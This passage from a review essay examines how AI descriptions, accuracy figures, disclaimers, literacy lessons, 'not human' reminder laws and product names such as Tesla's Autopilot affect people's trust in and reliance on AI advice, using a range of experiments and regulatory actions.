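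People who read the friendlier message were more willing to follow the AI, but this did not make them more accurate. People's first answers were right 64% of the time. If that was true of both groups, the switching rates in the table imply that about 58% of final answers were right with either message. People who read the friendlier message corrected more of their mistakes but also gave up more right answers.

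People followed the AI's advice more often when it was right, but this does not by itself show that they could partly tell good advice from bad. The AI always disagreed with the participant, and each question had only two possible answers, so the AI was right exactly when the participant had first been wrong. Its accuracy therefore varied by participant, from always wrong for someone who knew all six answers to always right for someone who got all six wrong.

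People may have followed correct advice more often only because they were less sure of the answers they got wrong. They might have switched just as readily on those questions if the AI had also been wrong. The experiment therefore can't show whether the friendlier message made people better or worse at noticing when the AI was right. To test that, researchers would have to set the AI's accuracy independently of the participants' answers. The percentages also don't show how people would treat an AI that usually agreed with them.

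Mizrak and colleagues propose that when people believe an AI understands them, they go on to believe that it knows the facts, which the researchers call a halo. They asked about these beliefs only after the six decisions, so they can't show that the beliefs came before the decisions. The friendlier message was also warmer, more personal and longer, and any of these differences could have mattered. For example, people may find it less embarrassing to change their first answer after being told it was reasonable.

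The framing was also part of the AI's replies, not a description read beforehand, so people saw it again before each final decision. This may help explain why it had an effect. Even so, it changed ratings more than actions. The standardised gap in perceived social intelligence was 0.64. On the same scale, the effect on following advice was about 0.23 when the advice was wrong and about 0.32 when it was right.

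### The same AI with a different accuracy figure

Telling people how often an AI is right should affect their reliance on it more directly than telling them that it cares. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports early experiments on the effect of stated accuracy. The experiments measured people's trust ratings and how often they changed their answers to match a model's.

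In one task, people predicted, with advice from a model, whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. According to *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), people given no accuracy figure ended up agreeing with the model about 75% of the time. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% made no difference, and one of 90% or 95% raised agreement only to about 80%. These figures count agreement with both right and wrong advice.

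The rise in final agreement from 75% to 80% understates how much more often people switched to the model's answer when shown the high figures. People given no figure switched in 30% of the cases where they had first disagreed with the model. For their final agreement to reach 75%, they must have already agreed with it about 64% of the time, and no description could have increased their reliance in those cases. If the people shown the high figures also began with 64% agreement, they must have switched in about 44% of disagreements to reach 80%, which is about 14 points more than the people given no figure.

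Gaole He and colleagues wondered whether people ignore accuracy figures because they don't understand percentages. In a loan-approval task with 281 people, they told some that the system was 75% accurate and explained the figure to some of these with an analogy. Another 248 people saw analogies from several areas of life. At best, the analogies raised stated trust a little. They did not make people better at following the system when it was right and their own judgment when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that people relied too little on the system because they overestimated their own skill at judging loans. If so, explaining the system's accuracy more clearly won't help much, because people also need to know how accurate they are themselves.

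*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) came closer to separating belief from action. In its experiment, extra information changed how accurate people thought an AI was when it gave one type of recommendation ("over 21"), but did not meaningfully change how people overall revised their own beliefs after seeing the AI's advice. The information may have been too weak to do so, since it barely changed people's average estimate of the AI's overall accuracy (68.2% with it, 67.0% without).

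People can also be told a high accuracy figure and still make little use of it. In the small study *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their own accuracy was 37.0% before they saw its answers and 49.8% afterwards. If the AI performed as described, they could have scored about 76% by copying it. This suggests a lot of under-reliance, but every participant was told the accuracy figure, so the study can't show how the figure affected reliance.

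Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, looked separately at the AI's right and wrong answers. They asked 94 students whether two photographs showed the same man. For three quarters of the pairs, students also saw the answer of a face-recognition program that was right about 93% of the time. The researchers labelled the program 95% accurate for some of these pairs, 70% accurate for others and of unknown accuracy for the rest. Students' overall accuracy was about the same with all three labels.

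The overall result combines two opposite effects, so it doesn't show either one. The estimates below, for a typical student and pair of faces, are calculated from the odds ratios that Kokje and colleagues report.

| Students' correct answers | Labelled 95% accurate | Labelled 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| When the program was right | 95% | 94% |
| When the program was wrong | 73% | 79% |

The lower figure made students slightly more likely to reject good answers and noticeably more likely to catch bad ones. But the program was seldom wrong, so over 1,000 pairs, a student given the lower figure would miss about nine answers she would otherwise have got right and avoid about five mistakes.

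The evidence for the pattern is only moderate. The difference between right and wrong predictions has a p-value of 0.019 for the 70% label and 0.045 for the unknown one, and in their general discussion Kokje and colleagues describe the result as not significant. Each student also saw only three or four wrong predictions under each label.

### Naming the source of advice

People can also learn from a label that advice comes from an AI. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. They paired the columnist's answers with answers from GPT-4, which was given one of his replies as an example of his style. They randomly assigned the 642 participants to three groups.

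| What participants saw | Share of choices favouring AI |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 53.7% |

The first group said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI, while the other two groups said which answer was more useful. Someone can prefer to ask a person about an affair and still think the AI wrote the better reply, so the AI's higher share in the other two groups may not mean that seeing the advice won people over. Only those two groups can be compared directly, and naming the sources lowered the AI's share by 6.9 percentage points.

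Ratings followed the same pattern. When people knew the sources, they rated the columnist's advice 0.28 points more useful than GPT-4's on a 7-point scale. When they didn't, they rated GPT-4's advice 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could explain.

The experiment measured preference rather than reliance, because nobody had to act on the advice. It also couldn't distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance, because the dilemmas had no agreed right answers to check the advice against.

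Some evidence from medicine suggests that a source label can also affect whether people accept advice. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reports that people with negative attitudes to AI agreed less often with its recommendations, and accepted advice more often when told it came from another human.

### Why actions move less than ratings

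Part of the difference comes from how researchers measure belief and reliance. Demand effects can inflate ratings, while agreement rates can hide a change in behaviour, as in the speed-dating task. But a real change in belief can also leave most decisions unchanged.

A description can change how accurate you think an AI is without changing whether you follow its answers. Suppose you are 60% sure of your answer to a two-option question, and an AI that you think is right 70% of the time disagrees. You should probably switch. If a glowing description raises your estimate of the AI's accuracy to 80%, you will still switch. Someone who is 90% sure of her answer will keep it in both cases. The description changes the decision only for people who are between 70% and 80% sure, whereas a rating scale can record even a small change in everyone's opinion.

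People also have more evidence when they judge an answer than when they judge an AI in general. When asked whether a chatbot is trustworthy, they may have little evidence beyond its description, but they can read a suggested sentence before deciding whether to accept it. Rismani and colleagues' participants said they chose suggestions that sounded like them or fitted what they had just written, and what they knew about the system seems to have mattered less.

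Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments support this explanation. When people's trust was low, the researchers showed some of them a message that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds before it answered, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message did not noticeably reduce inappropriate reliance. In another experiment, they showed people with low trust a few sentences of reasons for the AI's answer, and under-reliance fell by 13% to 31%. Reasons gave people something to assess, whereas the message only implied that the AI had worked harder. (The reasons came with a 15-second wait before the final decision, which may have helped too.)

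Low stakes are a less convincing explanation. Participants who lose little by getting a trivia question wrong may not bother to apply what they have read about the AI, but they may also not bother to check its answers, which would make them easier to influence. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered accuracy by 17.6 percentage points without stakes and by 16.1 points with them, a difference well within chance (p = 0.576). Higher stakes did reduce how much the advice raised people's confidence, from about 46 points to 36. The experiment varied whether people had AI advice, not how researchers described the AI, so higher stakes could still make descriptions matter more.

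Many people also follow AI advice readily before they have a reason to. In the experiment with the machine, tool and companion videos, people agreed with the fictitious model about 75% of the time even when they had watched no video. When agreement is already that high, praise can't raise it much. Mizrak and colleagues' participants followed only about a quarter of the neutral AI's recommendations, so the friendlier message could change their behaviour more.

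An unfavourable description often has little effect on how far people follow an AI's answers. High acceptance doesn't explain this, because it leaves plenty of room for acceptance to fall. In the speed-dating task, people who read that the model was only 60% accurate relied on it as much as people who read no figure. They may have already assumed a similar accuracy, or they may have needed to see the model make mistakes before relying on it less.

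*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to an AI's actual record. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it argued for the right answer with some people and a wrong one with others, so the researchers could examine good and bad advice separately.

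When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. People showed some awareness in their ratings of which chatbot was better, but they did not follow it more. Reliance tended to start high and fell only when people had evidence of mistakes. Conversations also persuaded people much more than simply stating the answer did, so a chatbot's arguments may outweigh an unfavourable description of it if users cannot check those arguments.

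## Warnings, disclaimers and other attempts to correct beliefs

Unfavourable descriptions often have little effect on how closely people follow an AI's advice, which is a problem for anyone trying to warn people about its mistakes. Chatbot companies show disclaimers next to answers, and schools teach pupils how language models go wrong. Several US states have passed laws requiring companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, to remind users that the chatbot is not human.

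### Lower trust and better judgement

A person can trust an AI less without getting better at judging its answers. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 two-option questions right, and a user accepts 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A warning could lead her to accept fewer answers of both kinds, or fewer of only the wrong ones.

| | Before the warning | Warier of everything | Warier of wrong answers only |
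|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Final answers correct | 72 | 60 | 76 |

Over-reliance falls by the same amount in both cases, but the user who became warier of everything loses 12 correct answers. Her mental model of the AI has not improved, because she is no better at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

If a warning reduces people's acceptance of correct and incorrect AI answers equally, their scores on two-option questions fall whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Many experimenters make the AI wrong on half the questions so that they can observe enough mistakes. In those experiments an equal drop doesn't change scores, so a warning that looks harmless there could lower scores with a more accurate AI.

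### Discrediting AI in advance

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested whether lowering people's trust in AI protects them from a misleading article. They used ChatGPT to write a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone.

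In the first experiment, 603 Americans were randomly assigned to six groups. Four groups read the article under ChatGPT's name. The first of these saw no other message, the second first read a paragraph praising AI, and the third first read that AI picks up human biases and sometimes makes things up. The fourth saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The fifth group read the article under a human name, and the sixth, a control group, read about a retiring radio host.

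Everyone then rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics and eight about trusting AI-generated information. Spearing and colleagues call the economics score "misinformation reliance", but it measures belief in specific claims rather than behavior.

The second experiment had 620 participants, a new article containing invented experts and statistics, and a longer explanation of why AI misleads. Some participants also read a correction after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory.

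The table compares each group with people who read the ChatGPT article and no other message. The differences are in standard deviations, mostly calculated from the published test statistics.

| Message | General trust in AI | Agreement with the article's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for AI (first experiment) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Why AI misleads (first) | −0.43 | −0.07, not significant |
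| Disclaimer (first) | No clear change | −0.07, not significant |
| Why AI misleads, longer (second) | −0.38 | −0.25, not significant |
| Correction (second) | No clear change | −0.36 |
| Longer explanation and correction (second) | −0.72 | −0.65 |

In both experiments, explaining why AI misleads lowered general trust, but neither clearly showed that the explanation made the article less persuasive. It may have helped a little, since agreement fell by an average of 0.16 across the two experiments, but the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.36.

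People rejected negative descriptions in several earlier experiments, but in this one criticism, but not praise, changed participants' trust. The criticism came with reasons, which may have made it more convincing than a bare statement that an AI is unreliable. A demand effect, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want, could also have contributed.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. Someone who has learned that AI invents evidence still has to work out whether a particular professor or 30% rise in patents is real. The article was about as persuasive under a human name, so readers may also have paid little attention to the source. If so, discrediting the source would do little to reduce the article's influence.

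The correction addressed the article's arguments, and it worked best when combined with the explanation. People who got both messages still agreed with the claims about 0.20 standard deviations more than the control group did. That gap could be due to chance, or it could be a remaining effect roughly a quarter the size of the original, so Spearing and colleagues go too far in concluding that the combination eliminated the article's influence. The correction also made it obvious which answers the researchers preferred.

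The experiments didn't include an accurate AI-written argument, so they can't show whether discrediting AI would have made people equally doubtful of true claims.

### Short disclaimers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer on both good and bad advice. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and asked them to estimate the number of beans in two jars. People answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a bonus for being right. For about a quarter of them, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the chatbot might not know their full situation.

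The figures below cover cases where people's first answers differed from the advice. For the beans, "followed" means moving more than halfway towards the AI's number.

| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed good advice | 66% | 71% |
| Logic: followed bad advice | 56% | 44% |
| Beans: followed good advice | 80% | 74% |
| Beans: followed bad advice | 61% | 53% |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer seems to have made people more selective about which advice they followed. They also gained less confidence from following bad advice than from following good advice, which was not clearly true without the disclaimer. On the bean task, the disclaimer led people to follow good and bad advice less by similar amounts, which is consistent with relying less on advice in general.

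The difference may arise because people can check an argument by rereading it, but can do little to check a guess about beans they can't see. ChatGPT's disclaimer may have failed in the economics experiment for the same reason. Bo and colleagues did not test this explanation, though, and their evidence for selectivity is modest. Only two of their 12 comparisons between the disclaimer and no disclaimer were statistically significant. The disclaimer also did not significantly improve people's final scores on the logic questions. Each question had five options, so some of the "over-reliance" the disclaimer prevented was people swapping one wrong answer for another.

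People are poor judges of whether a disclaimer works on them. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants said that disclaimers had influenced them moderately (3.25 on average), but their trust in the advice was generally high whichever disclaimer they saw, averaging 3.94 out of 5.

### Lessons about how AI works

A lesson can explain more than a one-line disclaimer, but it can still make people reject good answers. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), 36 Estonian students in their last year of school solved eight maths puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT. Half of the answers were wrong. Beforehand, 17 students read a short introduction to ChatGPT, and the other 19 read a longer text that also covered how it predicts words, its limitations and how to use it wisely.

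| | Short introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted ChatGPT's right answers | 81% | 63% |
| Accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers | 56% | 49% |

The lesson made students accept fewer right answers (p = 0.025). They also accepted fewer wrong answers, but that drop was smaller and could easily be chance. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 25 percentage points to 14, so the students may have become worse at telling them apart, although 36 people are too few to be sure. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong.

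The machine video similarly made people warier of contradictory answers, even though these were right as often as the rest. Asking people directly to be sceptical may not help either. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, published by the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which participants classified images with help from an AI whose advice gradually got worse. Asking participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to lower it.

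Some lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared 76 pupils who took a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. The trained pupils scored higher on a science task done with a language model and judged more accurately whether its answers were correct. The researchers recommend that schools teach practical habits, such as questioning an answer, as well as facts about how AI works. Teaching such habits may be why the workshop succeeded where the Estonian text failed, but the workshop was also much longer and its pupils were younger.

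A lesson can also teach people which questions to ask an AI, rather than which answers to accept. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both made people less willing to ask it questions in higher-risk situations. On a 5-point scale, willingness was about 2.4 after the animation and 2.7 after the images, compared with 3.1 in the control group. Willingness to ask lower-risk questions did not change, although trust in ChatGPT fell. The study measured stated intentions, and people could easily guess the approved answer because they had just seen a lesson about risky questions.

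Researchers can give users something to check, rather than leaving them to find the mistakes themselves as warnings and lessons do. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding sources to a model's answers made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. Adding explanations increased reliance on both, unless the explanations contained inconsistencies that revealed the mistakes.

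### Showing people an AI's supposed values

Writers can also rely too much on an AI whose suggestions contain no factual mistakes. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) were concerned that writing assistants make people's texts more alike and more Western. They asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey and turned its answers into bar charts. For example, GPT-4o rated family as very important and politics as not important at all.

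The researchers then asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts, on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for leave. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time. Gao and colleagues measured reliance as the share of characters in the finished text that came from the AI.

| What people did before writing | People | AI's share of the text |
|---|---|---|
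| Answered the values questions (baseline) | 40 | 36.4% |
| Saw the AI's values | 39 | 23.8% |
| Answered the questions, then saw the AI's values | 34 | 29.7% |
| Answered the questions, then saw the AI's values beside their own | 36 | 32.2% |

Gao and colleagues report an average fall of 20%, but only one group differed significantly from the baseline. People in that group saw the AI's values, and their share was about a third lower than the baseline. However, they had not answered the 15 questions about their own values that the baseline group answered before writing, and answering those questions might have tired people or changed how they wrote. The fairer comparison is with people who answered the same questions and then saw the AI's values. Their share was 6.7 points below the baseline, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.11).

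The significant result is also less certain than it looks, because the analysis treated each person's two texts as separate observations. If the AI's shares in a person's two texts were correlated above roughly 0.4, the result would no longer meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

If the fall was real, people seem to have relied less on the AI's suggestions in general, rather than rejecting only those that expressed values they didn't share. Most of the suggestions were neutral towards the values in the charts, so there would have been few to reject on those grounds. People who saw only the AI's values accepted nearly the same share of suggestions as the baseline group (7.7% against 8.7%), but they may have written more around the suggestions or deleted some that they had accepted.

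Among people who saw the charts, those whose values differed more from the AI's relied on it less, which could point to selectivity. But Indian participants relied on the AI far more than Americans did (44% of the text versus 18%). This analysis did not adjust for country, so any difference in values between the two countries could have produced the link.

A general withdrawal isn't necessarily bad here, because an essay about a favourite food has no right answer. The important outcome is whether the essays become more individual, and the results were mixed. On a scale where 1 means identical, the baseline similarity between essays on the same topic was 0.53. It was 0.46 among people who saw only the AI's values, but 0.58 and 0.60 in the other two groups that saw the values.

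### Reminding people that a chatbot is not human

Lawmakers have mostly tried to correct a simpler belief, that a chatbot is human. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires the operator of a companion chatbot to state clearly that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An earlier draft, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required reminders for all users.

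The law took effect in January 2026. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, calls it the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors. Other states have since chosen different schedules, which MultiState compares in *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*.

| Required reminders | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
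| Every three hours for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults, every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

New York's rules took effect in November 2025, but Washington's will not take effect until January 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). A second New York law, signed in October 2026, goes beyond reminders and bars developers from designing chatbots that pretend to be human with children, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

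Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, in an opinion paper of February 2026, dispute the claim that reminding people they are talking to a machine should make them less attached to it and harder to manipulate. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their view that reminders will do little for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, and could add to the distress of those who are already isolated. Laestadius told The Independent that current evidence does not support the idea that reminders reduce attachment.

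Their other objection is that reminders could backfire. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Reminding them of this might encourage them to reveal more and grow more attached. WUWM (2026) also reports the researchers' concern that the law does not protect what people tell a chatbot the way it protects what they tell a doctor or lawyer.

An experiment described by Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, suggests the opposite. People revealed more to a chatbot, and felt more supported, when the researchers led them to believe it was human. This supports California's notice for users who might mistake a chatbot for a human. It is weaker evidence for repeated reminders, because the experiment compared people who held different beliefs about whether the chatbot was human, while most users of companion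 chatbots presumably already know theirs is not. The experiment also doesn't refute the argument about confiding, since people who choose a companion chatbot may be unusually afraid of being judged.

Reminders that a chatbot is not human may also fail to change a user's belief that it cares about her. About half of the GPT-3 users in the 2023 experiment called it caring, although they knew it was a chatbot. Washington's lawmakers have partly dealt with this by regulating how chatbots behave as well as how they are described. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from using manipulative techniques to prolong an emotional relationship with a minor, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*.

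Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best, according to Michigan State University (2026). A company could test this by randomly varying the reminders its existing users see and measuring their attachment and distress over several months. Differences between state laws offer a rougher test, since New York requires companies to give adults reminders that California doesn't require.

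## Product names, the label "AI" and public beliefs

Outside experiments, people get most of their ideas about AI systems from product names, advertising and the news. They aren't exposed to these at random, so a survey can show what people believe but usually not why. For example, a survey by AAA (2020), a US motoring organisation, found that 40% of Americans thought driver-assistance systems with names like Autopilot and ProPILOT could drive a car by themselves. The names may have misled them, but we don't know how many would have thought the same of a system with a plainer name.

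Comparing owners of different products doesn't isolate the effect of the name. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey of about 600 regular users of systems from Cadillac, Nissan/Infiniti or Tesla. Cadillac's system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, while the other two require hands on the wheel almost all the time. If Tesla and Cadillac owners hold different beliefs, the cause could be the name, the design or the kind of person who buys each car.

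Surveys show that people can use a system without understanding it well. In *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (2023), only 27 of 287 users of driver assistance in China (9%) had a relatively strong mental model of its two basic functions, controlling speed and keeping the car in its lane.

### Names for driver-assistance systems

Researchers can measure the effect of a product name by randomly assigning names to survey respondents. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five product names, chosen at random, without naming the manufacturer or describing the system. All five names belonged to "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed but need the driver to watch the road throughout.

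According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot". For Super Cruise, ProPilot Assist, Traffic Jam Assist and Driving Assistant Plus, no more than 33% thought so. About 6% thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other names. Roughly 800 people answered for each name, so the 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

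People also underestimated what Super Cruise could do. It was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who let go of the wheel, because it monitors their eyes instead. Fewer people thought it was safe to let go with Super Cruise than with Autopilot, even though Autopilot's manual called its steering a "hands-on feature".

The random assignment shows that the name caused the difference, but not how. Some participants may have thought of an aeroplane's autopilot, while others may have recognised Tesla's product and remembered news stories about it. Participants were also given only a name, whereas a buyer can read the manual and take a test drive. IIHS describes fatal crashes in which Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. Those crashes don't show that the name was to blame, since drivers may also stop watching because the system has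 steered well for hours.

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) ran a study on a real road with 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. They trained the drivers to use Super Cruise in a Cadillac with its logos covered. They told half the drivers that the system was called "AutonoDrive" and the other half that it was called "DriveAssist". Drivers received the training as a booklet, a video or a demonstration. Both versions of the training gave the same basic safety information and contained no false statements, but the AutonoDrive version emphasised what the system could do and the DriveAssist version emphasised its limits.

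AAA published some of the differences.

| Drivers' beliefs about the system | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| It would avoid a car steering into their lane from the side (false) | 42% | 4% |
| It would slow down for a tight curve (false) | 56% | 27% |
| They would feel more comfortable eating while driving | 65% | 27% |
| They would feel more comfortable using a handheld phone | 45% | 13% |

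Even so, 88 of the 90 drivers knew that they had to pay attention to the road and be ready to take over at any time, so the AutonoDrive training did not convince people that the car drove itself. But it led them to expect the car to handle emergencies that it couldn't, and drivers who expect that may watch the road less carefully even though they know the rule.

The drivers then covered about 31 miles of motorway with a researcher beside them. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which published the study, reports that the AutonoDrive group spent more time with their hands away from the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. They were also more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control. The slow responses are more worrying than the hand position, because Super Cruise allows drivers to let go of the wheel. Singer and Jenness also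 cite a 2018 German simulator study with a similar result. People given an introduction that encouraged trust in an automated car looked away from the road more, took over more slowly and were more likely to crash than people given one that discouraged it.

So descriptions can change behaviour that matters, but these descriptions included much more than a name. In the AutonoDrive video, the driver smiled with her hands behind her head and used both hands to open a bottle of water. In the demonstration, the researcher lifted his hands dramatically off the wheel and vouched for the system. Participants may simply have copied what they saw. After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. This suggests the name had some influence, but also that many people noticed the exaggeration.

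A careful description did not protect people for long. After about 35 minutes of using the system, the share of the DriveAssist group who thought it would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. That is higher than the 56% in the AutonoDrive group before the drive. A quiet motorway gives drivers little chance to see the system fail, and they may have concluded from an easy trip that it could handle more than it can. (Studies that follow drivers for weeks are a better test of what longer experience does.)

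### AI washing and the regulation of names

AI washing is marketing that overstates how much AI a product contains, as with the "AI-assisted" mice, or what its AI can do. Tesla's marketing in California is a well-documented example of the second kind, although the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did not call it "AI washing".

From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and said the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive autonomously then and still can't, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). After a hearing in July 2025, a judge concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. The judge placed the name in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to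 mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. In December 2025 the DMV accepted the findings but gave Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot" in its marketing, and Tesla did so. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which it still uses in the United States.

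European regulators have pushed for a bigger change. Dutch regulators approved a more restrictive version of the system in April 2026 and stated that a car using it "is not self-driving", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). In October, Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading because the driver must pay attention at all times and remains fully responsible. Tesla now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the change as part of a deal in which Germany supports EU-wide approval.

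The new name is very close to "DriveAssist", but Tesla has kept much of its old sales pitch. Lambert reports that the German web page is a translation of the American one with the product name replaced. On it, Tesla still claims that the car can drive "almost anywhere" under supervision and is seven times safer than human drivers, and the last section is titled "The future is autonomous". In Singer and Jenness's experiment, the cautious name came with cautious text, pictures and tone of voice, so we can't tell how much changing the name alone will do. Comparing European drivers with American ones won't isolate the effect of the name either, because the software also differs.

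### Calling the same software "AI", an "algorithm" or a "computer program"

A company might also call its product "AI" because the word makes the product sound better. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) tested how people respond to different terms for decision-making software. In the first study, 397 people each rated one of ten terms. "Artificial intelligence" sounded more complex than "computer", less controllable than "computer program" and more human-like than most of the other terms. It also sounded more capable than "algorithm", "automated system" or "sophisticated statistical model", but about as capable as "computer" and "computer program".

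These ratings mostly reflect how people respond to the words themselves. The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in how familiar people found the thing it named, but someone who finds a computer more familiar than a statistical model isn't mistaken about any particular system. When Langer and colleagues asked how well the software would do 13 tasks compared with a human, the term made no significant difference. The estimated averages for the ten terms were within 0.2 points of each other on a 5-point scale. The task mattered far more, with the averages for identifying faces and diagnosing mental illness 1.7 points apart.

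The second study is closer to a same-system experiment. Langer and colleagues gave 622 people one of two short stories about an employee, Chris, and changed only the name of the decision-maker. In the factory story, the decision-maker assigned Chris a machine part to check. In the call-centre story, it judged his work from recordings of his calls. People who read the call-centre story trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". The paper presents this as an overall result, but its regression compares the terms only for the call-centre story. In the factory story, the "sophisticated statistical model" got the lowest ratings for trust and fairness.

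The terms also affected whether the researchers could reproduce an earlier finding that people trust software to assign work about as much as they trust a human manager. They reproduced it when they called the software a "computer program" or a "robot", but people trusted "artificial intelligence" significantly less than the manager. Langer and colleagues warn that studies could disagree just because their wording differs. That is plausible, but the finding also failed to hold up with "algorithm", the word the earlier study had used, so differences between the samples, or chance, must matter too. Each version of the story had only about 44 readers.

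The labels might still have no effect on what people do. Leffrang and Mueller (2023), in *AI Washing*, ran two online experiments in which people estimated numbers with the help of advice and had a financial incentive to do well. The researchers changed the adviser's label but not the advice. People followed human advisers more when their labels suggested greater expertise. Labels for algorithms changed how people said they perceived the algorithms, but the researchers found no effect on how far people followed them. The result for human advisers shows that the experiments could detect a label's effect on behaviour.

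An expert's title suggests that the advice is likely to be good, whereas "AI" identifies the kind of software that produced it and gives little information about its accuracy. This may be why the labels for algorithms had so little effect. *Preventing algorithm aversion* supports this explanation. In five studies with 1,167 people and financial incentives, participants made more use of algorithms with a "learning" label, which, unlike the word "AI" alone, emphasised that their predictions became more precise over time.

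The label "AI" can also put people off. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people read identical medical advice under different labels. They rated it less reliable and less empathetic when they thought it came from an AI, or from a physician working with an AI, than when they thought it came from a physician alone. They also said they were less willing to follow it, though the study didn't measure their behaviour. A company that exaggerates its use of AI may therefore raise expectations of a computer mouse but lower trust in a medical service. None of these studies measured whether people would buy the product.

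### Using an AI without trusting it

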